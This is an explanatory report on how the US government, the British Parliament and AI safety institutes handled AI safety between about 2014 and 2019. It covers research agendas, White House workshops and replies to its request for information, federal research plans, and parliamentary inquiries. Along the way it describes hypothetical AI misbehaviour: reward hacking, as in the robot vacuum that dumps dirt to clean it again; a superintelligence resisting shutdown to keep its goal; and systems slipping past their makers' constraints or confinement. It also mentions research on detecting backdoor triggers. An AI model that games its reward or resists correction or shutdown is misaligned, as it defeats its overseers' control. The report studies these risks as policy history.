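# How governments and institutions responded to AI safety before 2020

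## What did AI safety mean to policymakers around 2015, and how did it reach them?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm, from malfunctions in present products to a loss of human control over future systems. Between about 2014 and the end of 2019, governments, international organisations, professional bodies and companies began to treat it as a policy issue. They responded mostly with inquiries, reports, research plans and statements of principle. Enforceable laws, regulations or directives were rare.

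Officials who spoke of "AI safety" around 2015 could mean either near-term or long-term safety. Near-term safety concerned whether systems already in use or close to it, such as driverless cars and automated trading programs, worked as their makers intended, and whether the makers could show it. Long-term safety concerned systems at least as capable as people, and the fear that people might be unable to correct or stop them. A transport ministry could demand tests of a braking system, but in 2015 there were no systems as capable as people to test.

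### Present systems and the wrong goal

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda that many AI scientists endorsed at the time, covers both meanings. Its near-term part divides the engineering problem into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that a system does not behave badly even though it meets those requirements. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control is a person's ability to step in once the system is running.

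Verification had some successes in ordinary software, including seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that engineers had mathematically checked against its specification. A robot is harder to verify because its designer only partly knows its surroundings, so any proof is conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The proof gives no protection if the real world violates φ or if ψ was the wrong requirement.

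Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig gave an example of a wrong ψ. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The robot is working correctly, but its designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof will catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for the task of making a system's goals match what its designers or users intend.

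Russell and colleagues also listed legal questions. They remarked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thank-you notes. They asked whether lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, could comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban such weapons. Questions like these already fell within the remit of some ministry or regulator.

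### The long-term worry

General AI, or AGI, is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. A 2016 White House report, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, described it as a "notional future AI system". A superintelligence would far exceed any human in nearly every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his best-selling book *Superintelligence* (2014).

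*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out the core of Bostrom's argument in two steps. First, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine would not give up a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, just because it was very capable. Second, whatever its final goal, it would help the machine to stay in operation, keep that goal unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. A superintelligence with a bad goal would therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which would only waste electricity until somebody did.

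Many proponents added that a machine able to improve itself might improve very fast. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, doubted this. He argued that a dog still couldn't win at chess if it thought faster, that human-level intelligence is not an obvious threshold, and that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned the premise that advanced AI must be an agent with long-term plans. Bostrom answered that people would build a general-purpose agent because it would be so useful. Everitt and colleagues thought Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" but conceded that researchers agreed on little about whether or when AGI would arrive.

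The case for acting did not depend on settling this. Russell and colleagues compared safety research to home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. Their insurance argument supports "a modest investment" in research, but legislators could not determine from it alone what to forbid.

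### Four institutes

Four small organisations worked on the long-term question and later gave evidence to governments.

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom founded and directed, studied technical and policy responses to machines smarter than people.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge took in other threats to human survival as well. Its advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.
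- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, concentrated on the mathematical foundations of general AI, such as decision theory.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), in Boston, organised conferences, open letters and grants. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described it in 2015 as volunteer-run; it now has more than 35 full-time staff.

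The four organizations were not fully independent of one another. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded both CSER and FLI, and Bostrom sat on the scientific advisory boards of both. Officials who heard the same warning from Oxford, Cambridge and Boston were therefore hearing it, to a fair extent, from one circle of people.

### From newspaper article to research programme

Hawking and three co-authors, including Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, began the public phase with an article in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, just after the film *Transcendence* came out. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history", a line the University of Nottingham quotes on its blog. Bostrom's book followed. In December, an article on the World Economic Forum's site, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial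 intelligence* (2014), described the media as "buzzing" with Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. It also reported a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs within the century, but thought the date very hard to predict.

FLI then brought people worried about AI together with the AI profession at a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. In *The future of artificial intelligence* (2015), Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, described a gathering of AI leaders and researchers from several disciplines, with Tallinn among the funders. An open letter came out on 11 January. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind,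 the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society for AI.

The text they signed, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, or call for any government rules. This mildness is surely part of why so many people could sign it. It also means that the signatures, though good evidence that leading researchers wanted safety research, are poor evidence that they shared Bostrom's fears.

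Within days, on 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million for research grants, which FLI would administer. FLI set aside $6 million for the first call for proposals, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. Three projects tried to teach machines human preferences by having them observe people. Others dealt with machines that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and "meaningful human control" over weapons. FHI and CSER received £1 million between them for policy and technical work.

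Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might contribute nothing useful to safety and that the attention might provoke counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected the opposite. It also noted that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, possibly because small budgets had put off strong applicants.

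That was the technique behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. People could dismiss computer chess as formal logic, but Go had seemed too dependent on context for a machine to master, so the victory raised expectations of AI (Galanos 2023, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*), even though it was at only one board game.

In June 2016 researchers at Google, the new laboratory OpenAI and elsewhere published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its first author, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy to review the FLI applications. X, Google's former experimental laboratory, summarised the five problems for the White House that year:

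- avoiding negative side effects, so that a system does not disturb its surroundings in pursuit of its goal;
- avoiding reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of cleaning it;
- scalable oversight, so that a system behaves properly without constant supervision;
- safe exploration, which confines a system's experiments to harmless actions;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

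Every item applies to a product that a company might sell, and reward hacking is the same fault as the vacuum cleaner's. Yet reward hacking and scalable oversight also appeared on the list of "shovel ready" topics that Bostrom sent the White House on behalf of FHI, as ways to address long-term concerns. An official could now fund this work without holding any opinion about superintelligence. This framing had a drawback for those who cared most about the long term. Everitt and colleagues observed that in one Berkeley agenda of 2017, the connection to AGI had "all but vanished".

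### Who spoke for the field?

Officials reading the newspapers would mostly have seen warnings about AI's long-term risks from people who did not build AI. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of such warnings from 2014 to 2018 and traced their impact on policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. He calls the speakers "expanding experts", people who use prestige from their own field to speak about another. He found that their statements had systematically shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. He recommended bringing AI specialists into policymaking and studying the networks that linked the famous speakers to the new risk institutes.

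The evidence supports him on publicity. Even the University of Oxford (2015) announced its share of the FLI money under a headline that began "Elon Musk funds". His claim about the absence of experts needs qualifying, because Russell, Dietterich and the founders of DeepMind had all signed the letter. Even if a chronology shows that a warning passed from the press into a policy paper, that does not prove the warning changed what officials decided.

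AI researchers made their own complaint in the summer of 2016, when the White House issued a request for information, which invites written comments from the public before officials draft policy. Stephen Smith, replying for the AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom's book and "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" presented it. He added that AlphaGo had led people to credit machines with a general intelligence they did not have, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. Sven Koenig, replying for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, objected to the media attention given to "celebrity non-experts". He saw this partly as a safety problem, because people who overrate AI may use it carelessly where it is bound to fail.

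Neither man opposed safety work. Smith called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could no longer oversee them. That is closer to a binding rule than anything in the open letter. The scepticism is also easier to reconcile with surveys of the time than it first appears. In the most recent survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, from 2017, the median estimate among 352 presenters at two major machine-learning conferences was that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. A researcher could believe that and still find the headlines absurd. The disagreement has lasted. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a later University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they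 are not concerned about that threat.

### What a government can do, from weakest to strongest

A government that took either kind of safety seriously had six main instruments to choose from. They differ in what they can compel.

1. An inquiry can make witnesses answer questions, and in some parliaments it can make the government reply, but it cannot make anyone act on the answers.
2. A report puts findings and recommendations on record and compels nobody, including the government that published it.
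3. Research funding obliges the recipients to do the work they promised, but obliges no company to use the results.
4. Principles tell developers what the public may expect of them and carry no penalty for those who ignore them.
5. Technical standards can spell out exactly what an engineer must do, but they compel only where a law, a contract or a customer insists on them.
6. A binding rule compels everyone within its scope on pain of a penalty, though only as far as its drafters can define the conduct and an authority can detect a breach.

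Lawyers call legally enforceable rules hard law. Soft law covers principles, guidelines, standards and pledges, which set expectations that no authority can enforce directly. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for the technology. It usually combines research money, skills policy and industry policy, with some treatment of ethics and safety.

In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues date the first policy documents devoted to AI to 2016 and collect 49 from that year to the end of 2018. Ethics guidelines multiplied over the same period, and they report the criticism that these may serve groups that would rather avoid or delay binding regulation. The principle-implementation gap is the difference between what a published principle promises and what it requires anyone to do.

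Russell and colleagues proposed judging a policy by its force and also by whether anyone can verify compliance, whether it reduces risk, whether it stifles useful technology and whether it can adapt over time. In 2015, a rule for driverless cars had a fair chance of meeting these criteria, but a rule for superintelligence would have failed on verification alone because no inspector could have said what to look for.

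## What did the United States government do about AI safety?

Between 2016 and 2019, the United States government asked the public about AI safety, included it in two national research plans, funded some of the research and gave instructions to its own agencies. Congress passed no law in those years that imposed safety duties specifically on AI developers. The government developed most of its ideas in 2016, under President Obama, and the Trump administration kept more of them than the change of party might suggest.

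The work began on 3 May 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced a series of public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee to follow the technology and coordinate federal activity. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy, and its members came from agencies as different as the Social Security Administration and the CIA.

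### Five workshops

The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists five public workshops that OSTP held with universities and professional bodies between 24 May and 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person. Most of the workshops dealt with law, public uses and economic effects, but the one in Pittsburgh on 28 June, which Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted, was about safety and control.

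Dario Amodei spoke there, and several speakers referred to his new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was extensive testing, with specialised tests for each item on a long list of bad outcomes. The report gives the example of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although it had done well in tests of its accuracy across all photos. A test aimed at human faces could have caught the error.

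Moore's method catches only the outcomes that someone has thought to list. The report acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a system that leaves the "closed world" of the laboratory will meet situations its designers did not foresee.

Many at the workshop wanted AI developers to learn from the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. Those engineers know how to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. AI development still relied partly on intuition and experiment, and one of the report's 23 recommendations was that AI and safety professionals work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. The report also states that if practitioners cannot reach justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed", though no agency had the power to apply that rule to AI in general.

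### What 161 replies asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June and accepted replies until 22 July. The request listed eleven topics, the third of which was safety and control. Replies were voluntary and could run to 2,000 words. In September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House technology advisers, released the 161 responses.

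That number is a poor guide to the weight of opinion. The published collection, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes a reply that reads in full "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In another, a truck driver warns that automation will take his job. One student's reply and the reply from Google's laboratory X each appear twice. The longer submissions from organisations are more useful, because they show what each organisation wanted the government to do.

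Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four research topics, which MIRI reproduces. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also covered in "Concrete Problems". The other two were interruptibility, which would remove a system's incentive to resist people who want to stop it, and value learning, which would let a system infer what its users want without asking them, even though people do not always act rationally. Bostrom's institute had just worked on interruptibility with DeepMind.

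Researchers could do all four without a new law. Some people in industry shared Bostrom's concerns. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work on value alignment before serious problems occurred. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and wanted long-term discussion of its ethics.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business federation, disagreed about the danger. Tim Day, who wrote its reply, argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient and acquire a will of their own. This misses Bostrom's argument. A program can game its reward without a will or consciousness, as the robot vacuum cleaner did. Day had a stronger case when he objected to "broad, overarching regulation" of a young technology and asked expert agencies to take the lead in setting standards. He also supported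 government funding for basic research into safety and bias.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, went further. He wanted regulators to "stand down for the time being" and officials to avoid alarming language, since nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI. He wrote that government should intervene only if a cost-benefit analysis showed a clear need. That standard treats a risk nobody can measure as if it were close to zero, a mistake Russell and colleagues warn against in their home-insurance argument. Yet Hagemann, too, quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's call for more safety research.

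In his reply for the AAAI, the researchers' association, Stephen Smith expressed doubts about superintelligence and called for safety engineering. His reply was also the most favorable of the three to legislation. Smith asked the government to convene lawyers, AI researchers, insurers and consumer advocates to draft model laws on who is to blame for an AI system's decisions. He wanted legislatures to "put some reasonable statutes in place" rather than leave the law to develop through individual court cases. He thought the rules should depend on a system's autonomy and use, and that a single law for all AI would be a mistake.

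In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the replies showed a general consensus that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable. This accurately describes the replies from the Chamber, Niskanen, Facebook and the start-up lobby Engine, and Smith also opposed blanket laws. But the council added that commenters considered the goals and structure of existing regulation sufficient. That does not describe Smith, who asked for new statutes. None of the report's 23 recommendations included that request.

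### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The October report came out on the 12th with a companion research plan. Less than a page of the report discusses superintelligence. There, the council's Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades. The committee took this to be the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it.
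2. The best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. The government should therefore adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified.

The report stated its first premise, that general AI was "at least decades" away, more confidently than its evidence justified. One footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, 24 years after the report. Another footnote cites a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The committee used this record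 to caution against optimism about AI, but it is equally a reason to doubt the committee's own forecast, which looked much less safe within ten years.

The second premise depends on whether advanced systems fail in the same way as present ones. Smith thought they would. He wrote that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system, so ordinary safety engineering would carry over. Andrew Critch of MIRI disagreed in his own reply. He noted that machine-learning researchers often find it quicker to build something and see what happens than to reason from first principles. He thought this approach was useful for present systems but unacceptable for superintelligent ones, which might find clever ways around their makers' constraints. He wanted a theory that researchers could use before running such a system at all, even in a test. If he is right,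 Moore's list of tests is useful for systems that caption photographs but does little to prepare for general AI.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Some policies would differ between the two cases, but others would be the same, including better verification, more technical staff in government and a profession of AI safety engineers.

- Faster research. The report recommends more federal money for basic AI research. It quotes Jason Furman, then the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. If the long-term fears are baseless, faster progress is simply a gain. If they are justified, it also leaves less time to solve the problem of control, and extra money for capability ought to come with extra money for safety.
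- Reporting on systems in development. A regulator who worries about faulty products can wait until there is a product. A regulator who worries about general AI needs to know what laboratories are training before they release it. The government later acted on the second view: President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
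- Publication. The report favours open data, and some respondents wanted AI software to be open source by default. Openness helps outsiders to find bias and bugs, but nobody can take back a dangerous system once thousands of people have copied it.
- International agreements. These take years to negotiate, so a government that believed the fears would start long before it needed one.

The second premise contains a policy that would differ. If the government knew that general AI posed no danger, it would have little reason to fund research on managing it, so the argument depends heavily on the word "almost."

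In the committee's defence, it limited its claim to the near and medium term, and in 2016 it would have been hard to say which training runs a company should report. MIRI had reason to want more, but it called the report's result "very promising". The institute was used to hearing that its subject was science fiction, so a White House recommendation to invest in research on long-term risks was real progress.

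### Waiting for a warning

The argument also relies on a premise the committee did not list, that there will be a warning and time to act on it. The National Science and Technology Council did consider what a warning might look like. Researchers suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine housework a person can. The second was a single method that replaced several specialised ones. The third was solving a specific technical challenge, and the most commonly cited was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. In the report's example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish would use what it had learned to learn Chinese-to-French translation or to write poetry in Russian.

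The report therefore recommended that the subcommittee monitor milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that industry keep the government informed. No company had to comply, and the report warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive. The report also didn't specify what to do when a milestone was reached. Language models can now translate and write poetry in many languages, but reaching that point triggered no action because nobody had decided in advance what the response should be.

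Obama took the same view in an interview with *Wired* that autumn, which MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. As a precaution, he saw some sense in benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades, he thought, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. His optimism is reasonable on a timescale of fifty years, but if general AI was only ten years away, the people who would have to figure it out were already in office or about to be.

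### Products that already had a regulator

Because the committee's argument put so much weight on present risks, how the government handled them mattered. The report recommended starting from existing law. Regulators should ask which risks AI adds to a product, which it removes, and whether current rules already cover them. If new rules were needed but would raise costs or slow innovation, regulators should look for ways to reduce that burden without harming safety.

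Driverless cars were the main test of the government's approach to AI safety. On 20 September 2016 the Department of Transportation issued its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. Both were guidance, but the agency behind them could also grant exemptions for testing and get unsafe vehicles off the road. Emma Peck of Engine objected even to a hint that the department might require approval before a vehicle reached the road. She argued that machine-learning systems improve through use, so restricting their deployment could delay safety improvements.

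Two more recommendations concerned decisions about individuals, such as bail and sentencing, where ProPublica's reporters had found evidence of racial bias in a commercial risk score. Federal agencies that used AI for such decisions were to take "extra care" that it was effective and fair. Agencies that gave states and cities grants to use AI this way were to review the gr, terms. Grant conditions can bind recipients, so the second recommendation came closer to an enforceable rule than most of the report, but agencies were asked only for a review.

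### Strategy 4 of the research plan

The other half of the committee's bargain was research. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) sets out seven strategies for federally funded work, and the fourth is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. It names four sources of danger:

- Complex and uncertain environments. A system may face so many possible situations that nobody can test them all.
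- Emergent behaviour. A system that goes on learning after its release may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict.
- Goal misspecification. The goals in the program may differ from what the programmer intended, because human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions.
- Human-machine interaction. People respond to a system in different ways, and their responses can affect whether it is safe.

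The list came from a March 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems, and it includes the vacuum cleaner's fault under goal misspecification. Military engineers and people worried about superintelligence had identified some of the same problems from different starting points. This overlap supports the committee's view that work on present risks can help with later ones.

The plan then asks for research under five headings. The first is explainability, since a doctor, for example, needs reasons before acting on a system's diagnosis. Some older techniques, such as decision trees, can explain their results but are generally less accurate than deep learning. The second is trust, and the third is how to check systems, which includes building systems that can detect and repair their own faults. The fourth is security against attackers who contaminate training data or wear prosthetics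 to fool facial recognition.

The last heading is "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", and it has two sentences. They begin from the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, the plan requests four kinds of research:

1. Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system's behaviour still matched the goals its designers gave it.
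2. Confinement strategies would keep a system from getting out while people were still evaluating it.
3. Value learning would let a system infer its users' values, goals or intentions, as in Bostrom's proposal.
4. Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would stay the same however much the system rewrote the rest of itself.

This is remarkably direct for a government document of 2016. The plan also cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research agenda of Russell and colleagues, so the literature of the previous two years had reached the officials who wrote it. But the fourth request is a problem if designers give a machine the wrong values, because they would not want proof that those values cannot change. The four requests also leave out Bostrom's interruptibility, which was meant to preserve people's ability to step in.

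The plan did not require anyone to do this research. Its two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating AI research and to study the workforce. It reported that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, but did not specify how much of that went to safety or how much should.

### What survived into 2019

The Trump administration decided in August 2018 to revise the plan, and received nearly 50 comments after asking for them that September. The new version was the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, reported that nobody had asked to remove any of the seven strategies. The table compares the passages on safety and ethics, along with the overall structure.

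| Part of the plan | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | Seven | The same seven, plus one on partnerships with industry, universities and allies |
| Summary of Strategy 3, on ethics and law | Study the implications of AI and design systems that align with ethical, legal and societal goals | Research systems that incorporate these concerns "through technical mechanisms" |
| Summary of Strategy 4, on safety | Before systems are in widespread use, there must be assurance that they will operate safely | Advance knowledge of how to design reliable, dependable, safe and trustworthy systems |
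| Research headings in Strategy 4 | Explainability, trust, verification, security, long-term safety | The same five in the same order, after a new part on "robust and trustworthy" systems |

The heading on long-term safety and value alignment stayed the same, word for word, after the change of president. The summary of Strategy 4 was somewhat weaker, because the 2016 wording made assurance of safety a condition for widespread use, while the 2019 wording described it as a subject for research. The new plan also stated that it was "by design" concerned only with research and recommended no regulation. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update* (2020), a paper from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, found that the 2016 plan still predominated.

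The passage on long-term safety may have stayed in the plan because officials agreed with it, or because nobody thought it mattered enough to delete. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) suggests that the framework, at least, had lasting support. It reused text from both earlier plans, described the 2019 strategies as broadly valid and added a ninth strategy.

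### Where the research money went

The 2019 plan set expectations for the federal portfolio but no research agenda for any agency, so the agencies' own programmes are a better guide to what the government wanted. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, started several that match headings in Strategy 4. Its Explainable AI programme sought models that could give reasons for their results. Assured Autonomy sought ways to prove that vehicles and other machines with components that learn stay safe. In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme to develop defences against inputs designed to fool a model. The same year IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, launched TrojAI to detect hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model during training.

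All of this research was about near-term safety, and much of it would also be useful for more capable systems. As with any research funding, the contracts placed obligations only on the researchers.

The federal government took longer to start a programme resembling the long-term safety research that the White House had asked for under the last heading in Strategy 4. The nearest equivalent came seven years later, in 2023, when the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research in computer science, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and made its first awards, worth $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy, a private donor that had also helped to pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, was a partner and helped to fund the programme.

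### Orders, advice and resolutions, 2017 to 2019

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019, had more force than any other federal AI measure of these years, but it applied only to the government itself. According to the National Science and Technology Council's summary, the order directed agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets, improve access to data and computing, take the lead in technical standards and train workers. It also directed the White House budget office to write guidance for agencies that might regulate AI. The final guidance, issued in November 2020, instructed those agencies to avoid measures that would needlessly hamper innovation. Neither document placed new requirements on companies that built AI.

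The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on AI standards. In the plan, delivered in August 2019, NIST listed safety, risk management and trustworthiness among the areas that needed standards and urged agencies to take a more active part in writing them. American policy leaves standards to industry and makes them voluntary, so NIST could only encourage companies to adopt them. Its AI Risk Management Framework, which followed in 2023 and is probably the most widely used product of this work, is also voluntary.

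Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence authorisation act for 2019. The law required the commission to study AI and report, but did not require the president or Congress to act on its reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the commission's records, and in December 2019 a federal court ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

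The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, adopted five principles in October 2019: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the closest to the long-term concern, because it means people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The board could only advise, but in February 2020 the Defense Department adopted the principles as policy, which gave them authority over its staff and some influence over its suppliers. They apply to all military AI, unlike the Pentagon's older directive on autonomous weapons.

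Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI, but it never came to a vote. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 later created a similar committee. In 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the 23 Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute had published the year before. The principles include warnings about long-term risks from superintelligence and self-improving systems. The resolution expressed the legislature's opinion and was not legally binding.

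California also eventually passed a binding law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The 2018 resolution endorsing the principles probably had little influence on this law, since the legislature had mostly different members by then and was responding to far more capable AI systems.

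### Congress in December 2026

There is still no federal equivalent. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, let the government stop a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would demand of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models obtain approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

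That last power is hard to reconcile with the committee's 2016 argument, because a government that worried only about faulty products would have no use for it. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three proposals is law.

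## What did the British Parliament ask for, and what did the government grant?

The British Parliament pressed the government on AI safety through select committees, which hold inquiries and normally get a reply from ministers within two months. In 2016 a House of Commons committee asked for a permanent commission on AI, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a national code of principles. The government adopted neither proposal, but set up three bodies of its own without legal powers. It has since closed, renamed or absorbed all three.

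### A commission like Warnock's

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee therefore opened its own inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October, the same day as the White House report.

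Three of the institutes that worked on long-term safety (the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute) submitted joint evidence with the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford policy group. They asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired an official inquiry into in vitro fertilisation from 1982 to 1984, a few years after the birth of the first IVF baby. Her committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research with human embryos. Parliament put both into law in 1990, and the authority still licenses clinics.

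The institutes were therefore citing an inquiry that had led to binding rules. But IVF was easier to regulate, because there were already clinics to license and inspectors could check compliance with the 14-day limit, while nobody in 2016 could have named a comparable limit for general AI.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, wanted a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had disbanded. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

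The MPs accepted much of this. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public. It would draw up principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression". That phrase goes beyond faulty products to the possibility that AI itself might have to advance more slowly. The commission could only have given advice, but unlike Warnock's it would have been permanent, so it could have changed its advice as the technology changed.

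### Checking a machine that keeps learning

The committee's pages on safety are mostly about verification. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a British computing research body told the MPs that developers should be able to prove, test and measure a system's safety before releasing it. Other witnesses explained why developers could not yet do this. A network of robotics researchers called the task "extremely challenging" because engineers increasingly designed systems to keep learning after release. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, saw "no clear paths" to verifying such systems.

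Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told the committee that his own field was partly to blame. He said researchers had worked for slightly better scores at classifying images or translating text, and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary.

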